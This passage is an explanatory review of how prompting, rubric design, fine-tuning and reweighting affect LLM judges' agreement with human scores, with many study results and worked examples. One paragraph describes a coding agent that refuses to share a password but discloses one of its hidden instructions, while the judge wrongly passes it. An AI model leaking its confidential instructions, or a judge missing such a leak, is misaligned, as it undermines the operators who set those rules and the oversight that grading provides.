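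### Fuller definitions

Early tests found that detailed definitions helped only a little. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts that asked for a general quality score, prompts that named a criterion, and prompts that also defined the criterion and each score level, using eight datasets with human scores on 34 criteria. GPT-4-Turbo's average correlation with human scores was 0.414 with the general prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full definition. The definitions raised the correlation for Llama 3 8B, a small model, from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered it for Phi-3 from 0.367 to 0.334.

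GPT-4-Turbo could probably already interpret a word like "coherence" roughly as people do without a definition. Definitions helped most with judging how engaging a text is, a category that includes less standard criteria such as empathy or surprise in a story. For groundedness in dialogue, GPT-4-Turbo's correlation fell from 0.365 with only the criterion's name to 0.318 with its definition.

A rubric can make a much larger difference when it points out something the judge would otherwise ignore. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems, and included a list of each system's real weaknesses in the prompt. When they asked only for an overall pass or fail, Sonnet passed every report that omitted a planted weakness. With six specific checks, it caught all the flawed reports and still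 passed about 96 percent of the correct ones. This is a best case, because the person who wrote the checks knew which flaws to expect.

### Clearer to the judges, but no closer to people

If judges disagree about a rubric item, its wording may be ambiguous. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested whether rewriting such items without using human labels would make judges agree more with people.

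The texts were news summaries from SummEval, health replies from HealthBench and chat replies from USR. The five judges were three Claude models and two small models from OpenAI and Google. They first scored about a fifth of the texts on each part of the rubric separately. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the parts they disagreed on most, adding examples of a clear pass and a clear fail where the data contained them. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other parts, chosen at random, in the same way. The judges scored the remaining texts with each version of the rubric.

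The table shows how the judges' agreement with people changed from the original rubric to the targeted rewrite, with 95 percent intervals. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau for SummEval, Spearman's correlation for USR, and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 reflects how many cases of each verdict the judges find and how often they are right when they give that verdict.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges (α) | Change in agreement with people |
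|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

After correction for the number of comparisons, the only significant change from the original rubric was that judges agreed more with each other on SummEval. Targeting the disputed parts mattered there, since alpha was 0.074 higher than with random edits. But the judges got no closer to the experts, and the interval rules out more than a small improvement. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the targeted edits than after the random ones, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, though each interval includes zero.

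The likely reason is that an editor without human labels has to pick a meaning for an unclear item. If it changes "cautious enough about when to see a doctor" to "names at least three warning symptoms", judges will apply the new item more consistently, but the doctors who rated the answers may have cared more about whether the warning came first. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear items, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those items should mean.

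The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way, because the edits affected only 15 percent of the test items. The study also tested only one round of edits, made by a model from the same family as three of the judges.

### Scored examples

Examples with human scores can show a judge where people draw the line between one score and the next. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (May 2026) tested such examples in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using student essays that people had scored for traits such as organisation and word choice. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. In the fullest version of the prompt, the judge scored one trait per call and received three scored essays (strong, middling and weak) and background from the human graders' guidelines.

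On persuasive essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, was:

| Trait | All traits in one call | One call per trait | One call per trait, with examples and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.544 |
| Word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.455 | 0.459 | 0.553 |
| Conventions | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.472 |

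The examples and background raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five traits. On the same essays, they significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three of the five. Llama's agreement was higher than GPT-4o's before the examples were added, so it may have had less to gain from them.

The examples also have to match the task. Huynh and colleagues had both judges assess whether chatbot outputs met specific instructions, but the examples in the prompt came with different instructions. Agreement barely changed for GPT-4o (0.464 to 0.471) and fell slightly for Llama (0.445 to 0.426).

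### One call per criterion

Scoring each criterion in a separate call should reduce the halo effect, as it did for the cheaper judges in Sunkavalli's study of essays. In Huynh and colleagues' tests, separate calls made the largest difference on instruction following. GPT-4o's tau was 0.464 with one yes-or-no question per call and 0.167 when it answered all the questions about an output at once. Llama's was 0.445 and 0.166. When the judges answered all the questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes".

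The benefit was smaller on essays. Separate calls gave higher agreement on 12 of 13 traits for Llama but only 8 of 13 for GPT-4o. On two of the three essay tasks, GPT-4o did better on the first two traits when it scored all four in one call, and better on the last two when it scored them separately. This is consistent with early scores influencing later ones, but the traits always came in the same order, so the last two may have benefited for some other reason.

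Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics lower agreement. GPT-4o's tau for the overall score was 0.437 on the persuasive essays, whose rubric requires weighing several qualities at once. It was 0.695 and 0.629 on two tasks with simpler rubrics. The tasks used different essays on different subjects, so the rubric may not be the only cause of the gap.

### Splitting a criterion into parts

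Developers sometimes go further and split a single criterion into smaller checks, then combine the results. In principle, this replaces a vague impression with several narrow decisions. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, compared this method with asking the judge for one score using the original rubric.

The researchers tested five judge models on persuasive essays, replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), biology answers (BioTAQ) and logs of AI agents ordering DNA (TwistDNA). For the essays and harmful requests, a language model split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. For the biology answers and agent logs, the judge marked each required point in a separate call, and the researchers added up the marks. They also had a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail, and used DSPy, a program that automatically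 searches for better prompts.

The table gives GPT-4o's average distance from the expert score, as a share of the scale's full range, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Original rubric, one score | Split into parts | Rewritten by a model | Optimised by DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| HarmBench | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| BioTAQ | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
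| TwistDNA | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.141 | 0.188 |

Across five models and four benchmarks, the original rubric had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 15 of 20 cases. The main exception was BioTAQ, where an answer could have up to 22 required points. Marking them one at a time lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and helped two other small models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse. Smaller models may have trouble keeping track of a long list in one call.

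The researchers compared only overall scores, so this doesn't show that separate scores for clarity and factuality are a mistake. The experts had given each essay a single overall score, and they may not have reached it by adding up weighted sub-criteria. All five models were also fairly old by 2026.

Asgari and colleagues tested splitting a judgment into separate checks on a single dimension, faithfulness to a source. Sonnet 5.5 judged 160 answers from RAGTruth, half of them faithful, with the source in its prompt. They compared one overall verdict with sets of 3, 6 and 10 yes-or-no checks, where an answer had to pass every check to count as faithful.

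| Rubric | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 0.84 |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 0.76 |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 0.68 |

With ten checks, the judge caught slightly more errors but failed more than half of the sound answers. One check, which ruled out conclusions the source didn't directly support, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions. Those answers combined information from several passages, and the human annotators had accepted this.

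Much of the error came from the rule that an answer fails if it misses any one check. When Sonnet read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0 percent of the faithful answers. Splitting the verdict also lowered accuracy less on a set of conversation summaries, where balanced accuracy was 0.84 with one verdict and 0.80 with ten checks. A developer can keep separate checks for diagnosis without failing every answer that misses one.

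### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning is more likely to help a judge catch errors it can work out than errors that depend on facts it never learned. The limited evidence on single rubric dimensions shows little benefit.

For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had language models turn database entries into sentences in four languages. Judges scored each text's faithfulness to the entries from 1 to 5. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, used about twice as many reasoning tokens at high reasoning effort as at low effort. With high effort, its weighted kappa with human scores rose from 0.700 to 0.744 on 540 texts but fell slightly, from 0.750 to 0.739, on another 108. Comparing a sentence with a few database entries may not require much reasoning.

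Han and Kim tried HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation as well as a verdict. The judges' agreement with physicians, measured by F1, was 0.062 lower than when the prompt asked only for a verdict. Han and Kim say the explanation comes before the verdict, but the verdict comes first in their sample outputs. The judges may therefore have been explaining verdicts they had already given, so this result is poor evidence against having judges reason before they give a verdict.

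More reasoning might not fix the problem in one of those samples, where a HealthBench item counts as met only if the reply does not ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply made up entirely of questions should fail, but it marked the item as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. It would probably work better to ask the judge whether the reply asks follow-up questions, then flip the verdict in code.

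### The grading scale

A change of scale can affect how strictly a judge scores, and so how close its scores are to people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which can be written as

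$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance between items, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance from some raters being more lenient than others, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining error. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls if a judge is consistently a point too generous.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the judges' average and the students' average was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0-to-100 and 0.805 on 0-to-10. The ranking of the scales varied by task. The 0-to-10 scale had the lowest ICC overall but the highest for answers from MT-Bench. Each task had only 25 items, so when the measured ICC is 0.565, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.23 to 0.78.

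The students also rescored the items on each scale, and their scores may explain part of the difference. Among the six male students, agreement fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on 0-to-10, while the judges agreed with each other slightly better on 0-to-10 than on the other two scales. A developer whose human labels are already on a 0-to-10 scale therefore shouldn't expect the same gain from switching the judge to 0-to-5.

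The pass mark can matter more than the scale. In Asgari and colleagues' security task, models graded reports on a general 1-to-5 scale, and a report needed a 5 to pass. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5 percent of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2 percent and Opus 79.2 percent. With specific yes-or-no checks, the three models' pass rates were within a few percentage points of each other.

### Panels of judges

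Averaging a panel's scores can't correct mistakes that all its judges share, but it can reduce the others. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' data, the average of the six judges had an ICC of 0.853 with the students on the 0-to-5 scale. That was somewhat better than the best single judge, GPT-4o, at 0.816, even though the panel included much weaker judges, down to a small Mistral model at 0.596.

The gain was not enough to fix the panel's scoring on the hard tasks. On news summaries, the panel's ICC with the students was still only 0.582, although the students' average was highly reliable.

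### Prompts that fit only the examples used to tune them

A developer who keeps making these changes can end up with a prompt that fits one set of labels by accident. Kochelka and colleagues found this with their faithfulness prompt. They revised it repeatedly by running DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on 540 human-scored texts, then tested the final version on 108 new texts and with other judges.

| Judge | Weighted kappa on the 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa on the 108 new texts |
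|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on the new texts. The other judges did about as well on them as before, so the new texts can't simply have been harder. The revisions had probably corrected particular mistakes that DeepSeek made on the 540 texts without making it better at the task. The size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 108 new texts.

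The choice of judge also affected the study's main result. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models write less faithfully when the data contradict what they learned in training. Faithfulness dropped by 0.177 points with DeepSeek as the judge and by 0.049 with Kimi K3. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they would have reported an effect more than three times as large.

Automatic tuning on artificial examples can go wrong in a similar way. Dev and colleagues tuned their DSPy prompts on synthetic answers. On TwistDNA, four of the five models then had an identical average error of 0.188, which suggests that the optimised prompts led these models to give nearly every log the same score.

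Asking a model to review a rubric without giving it any labels can be even worse. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, 97 percent of correct reports passed a handwritten security rubric. After a model revised the rubric for gaps and ambiguities, only 6 percent passed, because the model had added requirements that were never part of the task, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses. Testing the prompt on a small set of labelled texts that weren't used to write it would reveal all three problems.

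### Which dimensions prompting has fixed

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes RuVerBench, the best recent measure of what judges can do with clearly worded rubric items. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs one item with either a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens, or a log of an AI agent writing code, averaging about 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every case and agreed on 90.4 percent of them (kappa 0.808) before settling their differences.

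The table gives the balanced accuracy of 3 of the 18 judges.

| Type of item | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | 0.956 | 0.951 | 0.952 |
| Reports: dates and numbers | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.850 |
| Reports: logic | 0.957 | 0.864 | 0.877 |
| Reports: facts | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.897 |
| Coding: requested outcome | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.860 |
| Coding: planning | 0.837 | 0.926 | 0.878 |
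| Coding: tool use | 0.903 | 0.897 | 0.721 |
| Coding: rules | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.860 |

Human annotators averaged 0.945 on the reports and 0.905 on the coding logs. The best judges, Gemini on reports (0.947) and GPT-5.4 on coding (0.894), were about as accurate. Prompt wording mattered more for weaker judges. Checking several items in one call saved time but lowered accuracy. Majority voting helped, though each extra vote added less.

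Even when a rubric item is clear, a judge can answer an easier question instead. In one simplified example, the judge must decide whether a coding agent avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The agent refuses to share a password but mentions the secret rule that forbids sharing it. The judge passes the agent for refusing to reveal secrets, even though the agent revealed one of its hidden instructions.

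These scores exclude the about 6 percent of original items that Peng and colleagues removed as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including items that depended on outside information. The "facts" items therefore don't measure whether a judge can check an arbitrary claim from memory. Prompting now brings a strong judge close to human accuracy on format, and on facts and numbers that it can check against the item and the material in front of it.

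Better prompts have improved the scoring of writing quality less consistently. Scored examples helped GPT-4o on every trait of the persuasive essays, but its tau was only 0.47 to 0.55. In Kochelka and colleagues' study, Kimi K3's weighted kappa was 0.553 on fluency and about 0.71 on faithfulness. It also scored fluency half a point lower than people did. Better instructions might correct that strictness, but the gap also varied by language.

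Prompting has done little to improve LLM judges on items where people disagree. In Huynh and colleagues' instruction-following data, GPT-4o's tau with the average human score was 0.792 when all three raters agreed, 0.559 when two agreed and 0.220 when all three gave different scores. Part of this drop occurs because three different scores on a 1-to-5 scale always average between 2 and 4, which leaves less variation for the judge to match. Human agreement mattered less on the essays, where it made a significant difference on only one of three tasks.

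Judging factuality without a source remains the hardest case for prompting. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, Li, Zhao and colleagues' six-judge panel had an ICC of 0.565 with the students on its best scale and 0.404 on its worst. The students may also have made factual mistakes. General instructions helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash with factual comparisons in Yue and colleagues' tests, but a judge that has learned the wrong limit for paracetamol still needs the leaflet to check the headache answer.

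## What fine-tuning and reweighting change

A prompt can specify what a judge should look for, but it doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it on example judgments. With reweighting, the model stays the same and compares answers on many separate qualities, and the developer uses labelled examples to set how much each quality counts towards the verdict.

The reason a judge favours the headache answer with the 6-gram limit determines whether fine-tuning or reweighting would correct it. If the judge gives nearly every answer a 4 or 5, fine-tuning can make it use more of the scale. If it detects the wrong dose but gives more weight to clear writing, either method can change that weighting. If it doesn't detect the wrong dose, reweighting can't help, and there is little evidence that fine-tuning on human scores helps much either.

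### How developers train a judge

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2025) describes three methods for fine-tuning a judge. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to reproduce correct judgments, often written by a stronger "teacher" model. In preference optimisation, it learns from a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same answers, and becomes more likely to write the correct one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own judgments and gets a reward when the verdict matches the label.

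All three methods depend on the labels. If the people who supplied them didn't check the facts, the judge can learn to make the same mistakes.

### Wider scores but little more agreement

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* tested fine-tuning on its second dataset, the health answers scored for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. It trained three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse) on 5,683 human scores. It also trained some versions with preference optimisation on 2,935 pairs of answers for which people had picked the better one. The test covered 405 answers to questions that were not in the training data.

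The table shows averages over the best version of each model. Spread is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human scores, so a spread of 1 means the two sets of scores vary equally.

| Version of the judge | Spread | Angle to human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.319 | 87.7° | 0.081 |
| Original model with human-rated examples in the prompt | 0.624 | 88.3° | 0.122 |
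| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.074 | 87.1° | 0.129 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation | 1.078 | 87.1° | 0.132 |

The angle is another way to express a correlation. For one rubric dimension, subtract the average from the judge's scores and treat the results as the coordinates of an arrow, with one coordinate per text. Do the same for the human scores. The angle between the two arrows is

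$$\theta = \arccos |r|$$

where $r$ is Pearson's correlation. A perfect correlation gives 0°, a correlation of 0.5 gives 60°, and no correlation gives 90°. The angles in the table cover all four dimensions at once and reflect the worst-matched direction, so they are larger than this formula would give for the correlations beside them.

Fine-tuning more than tripled the spread but moved the angle by only 0.6 degrees. Each judge's angle has a 95 percent interval about 6 degrees wide, so the 0.6-degree change is indistinguishable from no change. Randomly shuffling the human scores gave an average angle of 88.8 degrees, not much worse than the trained judges achieved.

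A judge's scores can spread out without agreeing more closely with people's scores. If every score's distance from the judge's average doubles, the judge's ranking of the texts and its correlation with people stay the same. If the judge had scored the 6-gram answer above average for accuracy, that score would now be twice as far above average.

For every model and method, at most 3.5 percent of the change in scores was towards the human scores. Some of the rest exaggerated the judge's original scores, but most moved them in unrelated directions.

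The correlation rose from 0.081 to 0.129 with supervised fine-tuning, but more than half of that gain came from Aya Expanse, which started at only 0.011. Sarvam-M's correlation rose from 0.106 to 0.127. These gains may be slightly too high because the best version of each model was picked using the test results.

Fine-tuning had opposite effects on different dimensions, which the average obscures. It raised agreement on accuracy, but it also made the judge's accuracy scores vary about twice as much as human scores. On completeness, the correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.079, even though the training data included human completeness scores.

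Human-rated examples helped more, at least for Sarvam-M. With three in its prompt, a preference-optimised version reached a correlation of 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5, and improved on all four dimensions. But the original Sarvam-M also reached 0.184 with examples and without that training. The trained version's advantage was on completeness, where examples alone made no difference.

These results can't show how well training could work with better labels, because nobody can tell how well this dataset's raters agreed. If their scores were mostly noise, even a much better judge would have stayed close to 90°. The judges also scored accuracy from general knowledge, without a source.

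### Perceiving a quality and prioritising it

A judge can disagree with people because it doesn't perceive a quality or because it weights that quality differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes. It had 21 judges pick the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. The judges ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion.

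Each judge also picked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth, verbosity and factual accuracy. The researchers asked about each attribute in a separate call and repeated the question with the order of the answers swapped, for a total of 182.7 million calls. They call these comparisons "perception" and call the weight each attribute has in the overall choice "prioritisation".

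They estimated the weights with a logistic model:

$$P_j(A) = \sigma\left(b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_{jk}\, d_{jk}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

$P_j(A)$ is the estimated probability that judge $j$ chooses answer A. For each attribute $k$, $d_{jk}$ is 1 if the judge finds more of it in answer A, −1 if it finds more in answer B, and 0 if it gives no consistent verdict. The weight of that attribute is $w_{jk}$, and $b_j$ captures any general tendency to choose A. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights describe the judge's choices, but the judge may not make those choices by adding up attributes.

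Judges often agreed on the attributes even when they chose different winners. In one case, 8 judges preferred one home workout plan and 11 preferred another. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict found the first more insightful. Across the collection, pairs of judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9 percent of attribute comparisons. This figure excludes the two smallest models, which mostly chose whichever answer was shown second.

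Judges agreed much less on some of the attributes that matter most. With all 21 judges included, two judges that had chosen different winners agreed on which answer was more harmful in 91.5 percent of comparisons, but they agreed on which was more factually accurate in only 64.2 percent and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0 percent. Agreement by chance would be 50 percent.

The 64.2 percent figure covers only pairs of answers where judges chose different winners, so it understates how often judges agree about accuracy overall. Across all pairs, the 19 larger judges agreed on accuracy about 85 percent of the time. Judges that disagree about accuracy are more likely to choose different winners, so such disagreements are overrepresented in the 64.2 percent figure. A halo effect could produce the same pattern if judges rate whichever answer they prefer as more accurate. Both figures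 measure agreement between judges, not how often the judges were right.

The high overall agreement also depends on counting only comparisons in which each judge gave the same definite verdict in both orders. When the judges chose different winners, only 22 percent of comparisons met that condition. In a check that used only the first order, two judges agreed about as often on attribute comparisons (76.5 percent) as on overall winners (76.7 percent). Judges therefore give clear, stable and shared verdicts on some attributes, but their verdicts on many others are unstable.

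Judges do seem to have different priorities. Estimates of one judge's weights from two separate halves of the data were very similar, but weights from different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. With the same attribute comparisons for every judge, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to instruction following than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

Differences in how judges perceive attributes may matter more than differences in how they weight them. The logistic model predicted a judge's choices with 82.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.9 percent when the researchers replaced the judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, and to 73.9 percent when they replaced its attribute comparisons instead. Cao and colleagues caution that the two replacements are not equally large changes, so the drops in accuracy don't measure how much disagreement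 each kind of difference causes.

### A small example of reweighting

A developer reweights a judge by keeping its attribute comparisons and fitting new weights to labels from people or another trusted source. Suppose a judge compares two answers about headaches, where answer A is clearer but gives the dose limit as 6 grams, and answer B gives the correct limit of 4 grams. The judge scores the pair 1 on clarity, which favors A, and −1 on accuracy, which favors B.

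If the judge's weights are 2 for clarity and 1 for accuracy, and $b_j$ is 0, the total is $2 - 1 = 1$, and the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. Fitting the weights to doctors' choices might give 0.5 for clarity and 3 for accuracy. The total would then be $0.5 - 3 = -2.5$, and the probability of choosing A would fall to 0.08.

Now suppose the judge treats 6 grams as correct, so it rates A as both clearer and more accurate. The table gives the probability that it chooses A.

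| What the judge believes | Original weights | Weights fitted to doctors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| B is more accurate | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| A is more accurate | 0.95 | 0.97 |

When the judge has the wrong belief, the new weights make it slightly more likely to choose the dangerous answer. The developer could give accuracy a negative weight, but that would reverse the verdict on every pair where the judge is right about the facts.

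Fitting the weights to more labels wouldn't solve this. Suppose accuracy is the only attribute, the doctors always choose the more accurate answer, and the judge identifies that answer correctly in a share $a$ of pairs. If A and B are equally likely to be the more accurate one, the best weight is

$$w = \ln \frac{a}{1-a}$$

This weight is 2.2 for a judge that is right 90 percent of the time, 0.4 for one that is right 60 percent of the time, and 0 for one at chance. Reweighting would therefore discard the last judge's verdicts on accuracy. The formula only combines the comparisons it receives, so it can't recover information about the dose that they don't contain.

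### Reweighting compared with fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues fitted separate weights for each of the 17 datasets and tested them on held-out pairs. Average agreement with the datasets' labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and all 21 judges improved. The labels came from people, other models and benchmarks with their own criteria.

A gain of 29 points on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, raised the average disproportionately. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points. The researchers had used only RM-Bench pairs in which a plain answer was right and a longer, more heavily formatted one was wrong, so the new weights could do well by favouring short, plain answers.

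Reweighting lowered average accuracy on JudgeBench, the test of objective correctness, from 73.22 to 70.86 percent. Kimi K3 fell from 93.5 to 80.5 percent. A strong judge can work out the answer to many of these questions, and a weighted sum of attribute comparisons may lose much of that reasoning. Reweighting also had only 463 training pairs for fitting 87 weights. Some weak judges improved a lot, including a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that rose from 50.6 to 66.9 percent. But with only 154 test pairs, the results for single judges are imprecise.

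The researchers also compared reweighting with supervised fine-tuning on four judges. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each judge matched the label.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
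| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |

With 256 labels per dataset, or 4,352 in total, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges, and fine-tuning made two of them worse than they were originally. With all 35,156 labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. The researchers ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

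The difference probably arises because a label such as "B is better" leaves out the reason. With only a few hundred of these labels, fine-tuning can't easily separate the effect of B's dose from that of its length or tone. Reweighting simplifies the problem by keeping the attribute comparisons fixed. With many more labels, fine-tuning can learn patterns that a single set of weights can't express, such as a preference for brevity on some questions and detail on others.

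Fine-tuning on all the labels might also have improved how well the judges assess accuracy, but the study reports only how often their overall choices matched the labels. To find out, the researchers would have to ask the fine-tuned judges about each attribute again and compare their answers with facts that people had checked.

Some of reweighting's gain may come from removing some position bias rather than from the new weights. The original judges chose a winner after seeing each pair in one order, while reweighting uses only attribute comparisons that gave the same result in both orders. Comparing 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls per pair. Using only the six most heavily weighted attributes takes 12 calls and kept most of the gain. Qwen3.5-9B reached 70.94 percent this way, compared with 68.14 percent when the same six attributes went into a written rubric. Six-attribute reweighting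 beat the written rubric for three of the four judges and was almost equal for the fourth.

### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Training a judge to reason could improve its perception by revealing errors that a quick reading misses. In the best available comparison by category, Feng and colleagues gave fine-tuned judges and their original models pairs of similar answers in both orders. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a judge's two verdicts conflicted, so lower is better. Both fine-tuned judges started from Qwen2.5-7B, and JudgeLRM learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

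| Type of question | Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeLRM-7B | M-Prometheus-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.2 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Safety | 84.0 | 50.2 | 45.1 |
| Factuality | 84.7 | 76.5 | 56.4 |
| Precise instructions | 76.5 | 69.5 | 51.6 |
| Staying on the question | 91.1 | 81.1 | 61.3 |

JudgeLRM became much more consistent on mathematics and safety but only slightly more consistent on factuality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes factuality as a test of whether a judge detects hallucinations and other basic errors. The difference between mathematics and factuality fits the idea that reasoning helps most when a judge can work out the answer, but the large improvement on safety fits less well, because there is usually nothing to calculate. M-Prometheus improved by at least 30 percent in every category, so training can raise low consistency on factual questions. The two judges had different training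 data, so the table can't show which training method is better.

The smaller JudgeLRM-3B was less consistent on factuality than its original model, with conflicts rising from 75.8 to 90.9 percent of pairs. Its consistency on mathematics was nearly the same. Feng and colleagues suggest that JudgeLRM learned biases from its training data, and that the smaller model was more likely to overfit to them.

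These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Among 13 general-purpose models, those with fewer conflicts also tended to make fewer errors on labelled questions (correlation 0.89), but this relationship might not hold for models trained specifically as judges.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the accuracy of TIR-Judge, the judges trained to run code, by type of task, not by rubric dimension. On RM-Bench, an 8-billion-parameter version chose the better answer in 93.5 percent of safety pairs, 89.0 percent of mathematics pairs and 78.6 percent of chat pairs. It did worst on code pairs, at 67.7 percent, even though it could run code. None of these categories tests factuality separately.

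### New questions, newer models and new rubrics

What a judge learns from fine-tuning also may not carry over to a new task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that fine-tuning on one task with a fixed prompt turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier". Two versions of the model Vicuna, one trained to write its verdict and the other to output only a class or score, gave similar results. This suggests that the first had learned to predict the training labels rather than a more general way of judging.

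Singh and colleagues tested newer judges on pairs of answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. They trained three judge models on answers from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on answers from models that solved 42 to 50 percent. All the judges trained on the mathematics problems did worse on the stronger models' answers.

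Training judges on answers similar to the stronger models' improved the results, so at least some of the drop in performance came from outdated training data, even if those answers were also harder to judge. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did comparatively well on weaker models' answers. A developer who fine-tunes a judge on today's chatbot will therefore probably need to retrain it when the chatbot improves.

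The judges also did somewhat worse on questions that were not in their training data. Singh and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, and the judges' only task was to choose the correct answer. Their results therefore don't show whether a judge trained to score clarity could also score factuality.

Cao and colleagues' data suggest that learned priorities may not transfer between datasets. Choosing the more verbose answer matched the labels 79 percent of the time in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, but only 27 percent in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. A judge that learned from Nectar to reward verbosity would often be wrong on PPE Best-of-K. The more accurate answer won more than half the time in each of the 17 datasets, so a preference for accuracy should transfer better, if the judge can tell which answer is more accurate.

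Training a judge on many different rubrics can make it more flexible. Tiwari describes Prometheus and Prometheus 2, a family of open judges that score texts against criteria the user supplies. But a judge can accept a new criterion and still apply it badly. If the user adds "states the correct maximum dose", the judge still has to know the dose or find it in the prompt. When the source is in the prompt, training can improve how well the judge compares the text with it, as it did for the small MiniCheck model on financial claims.
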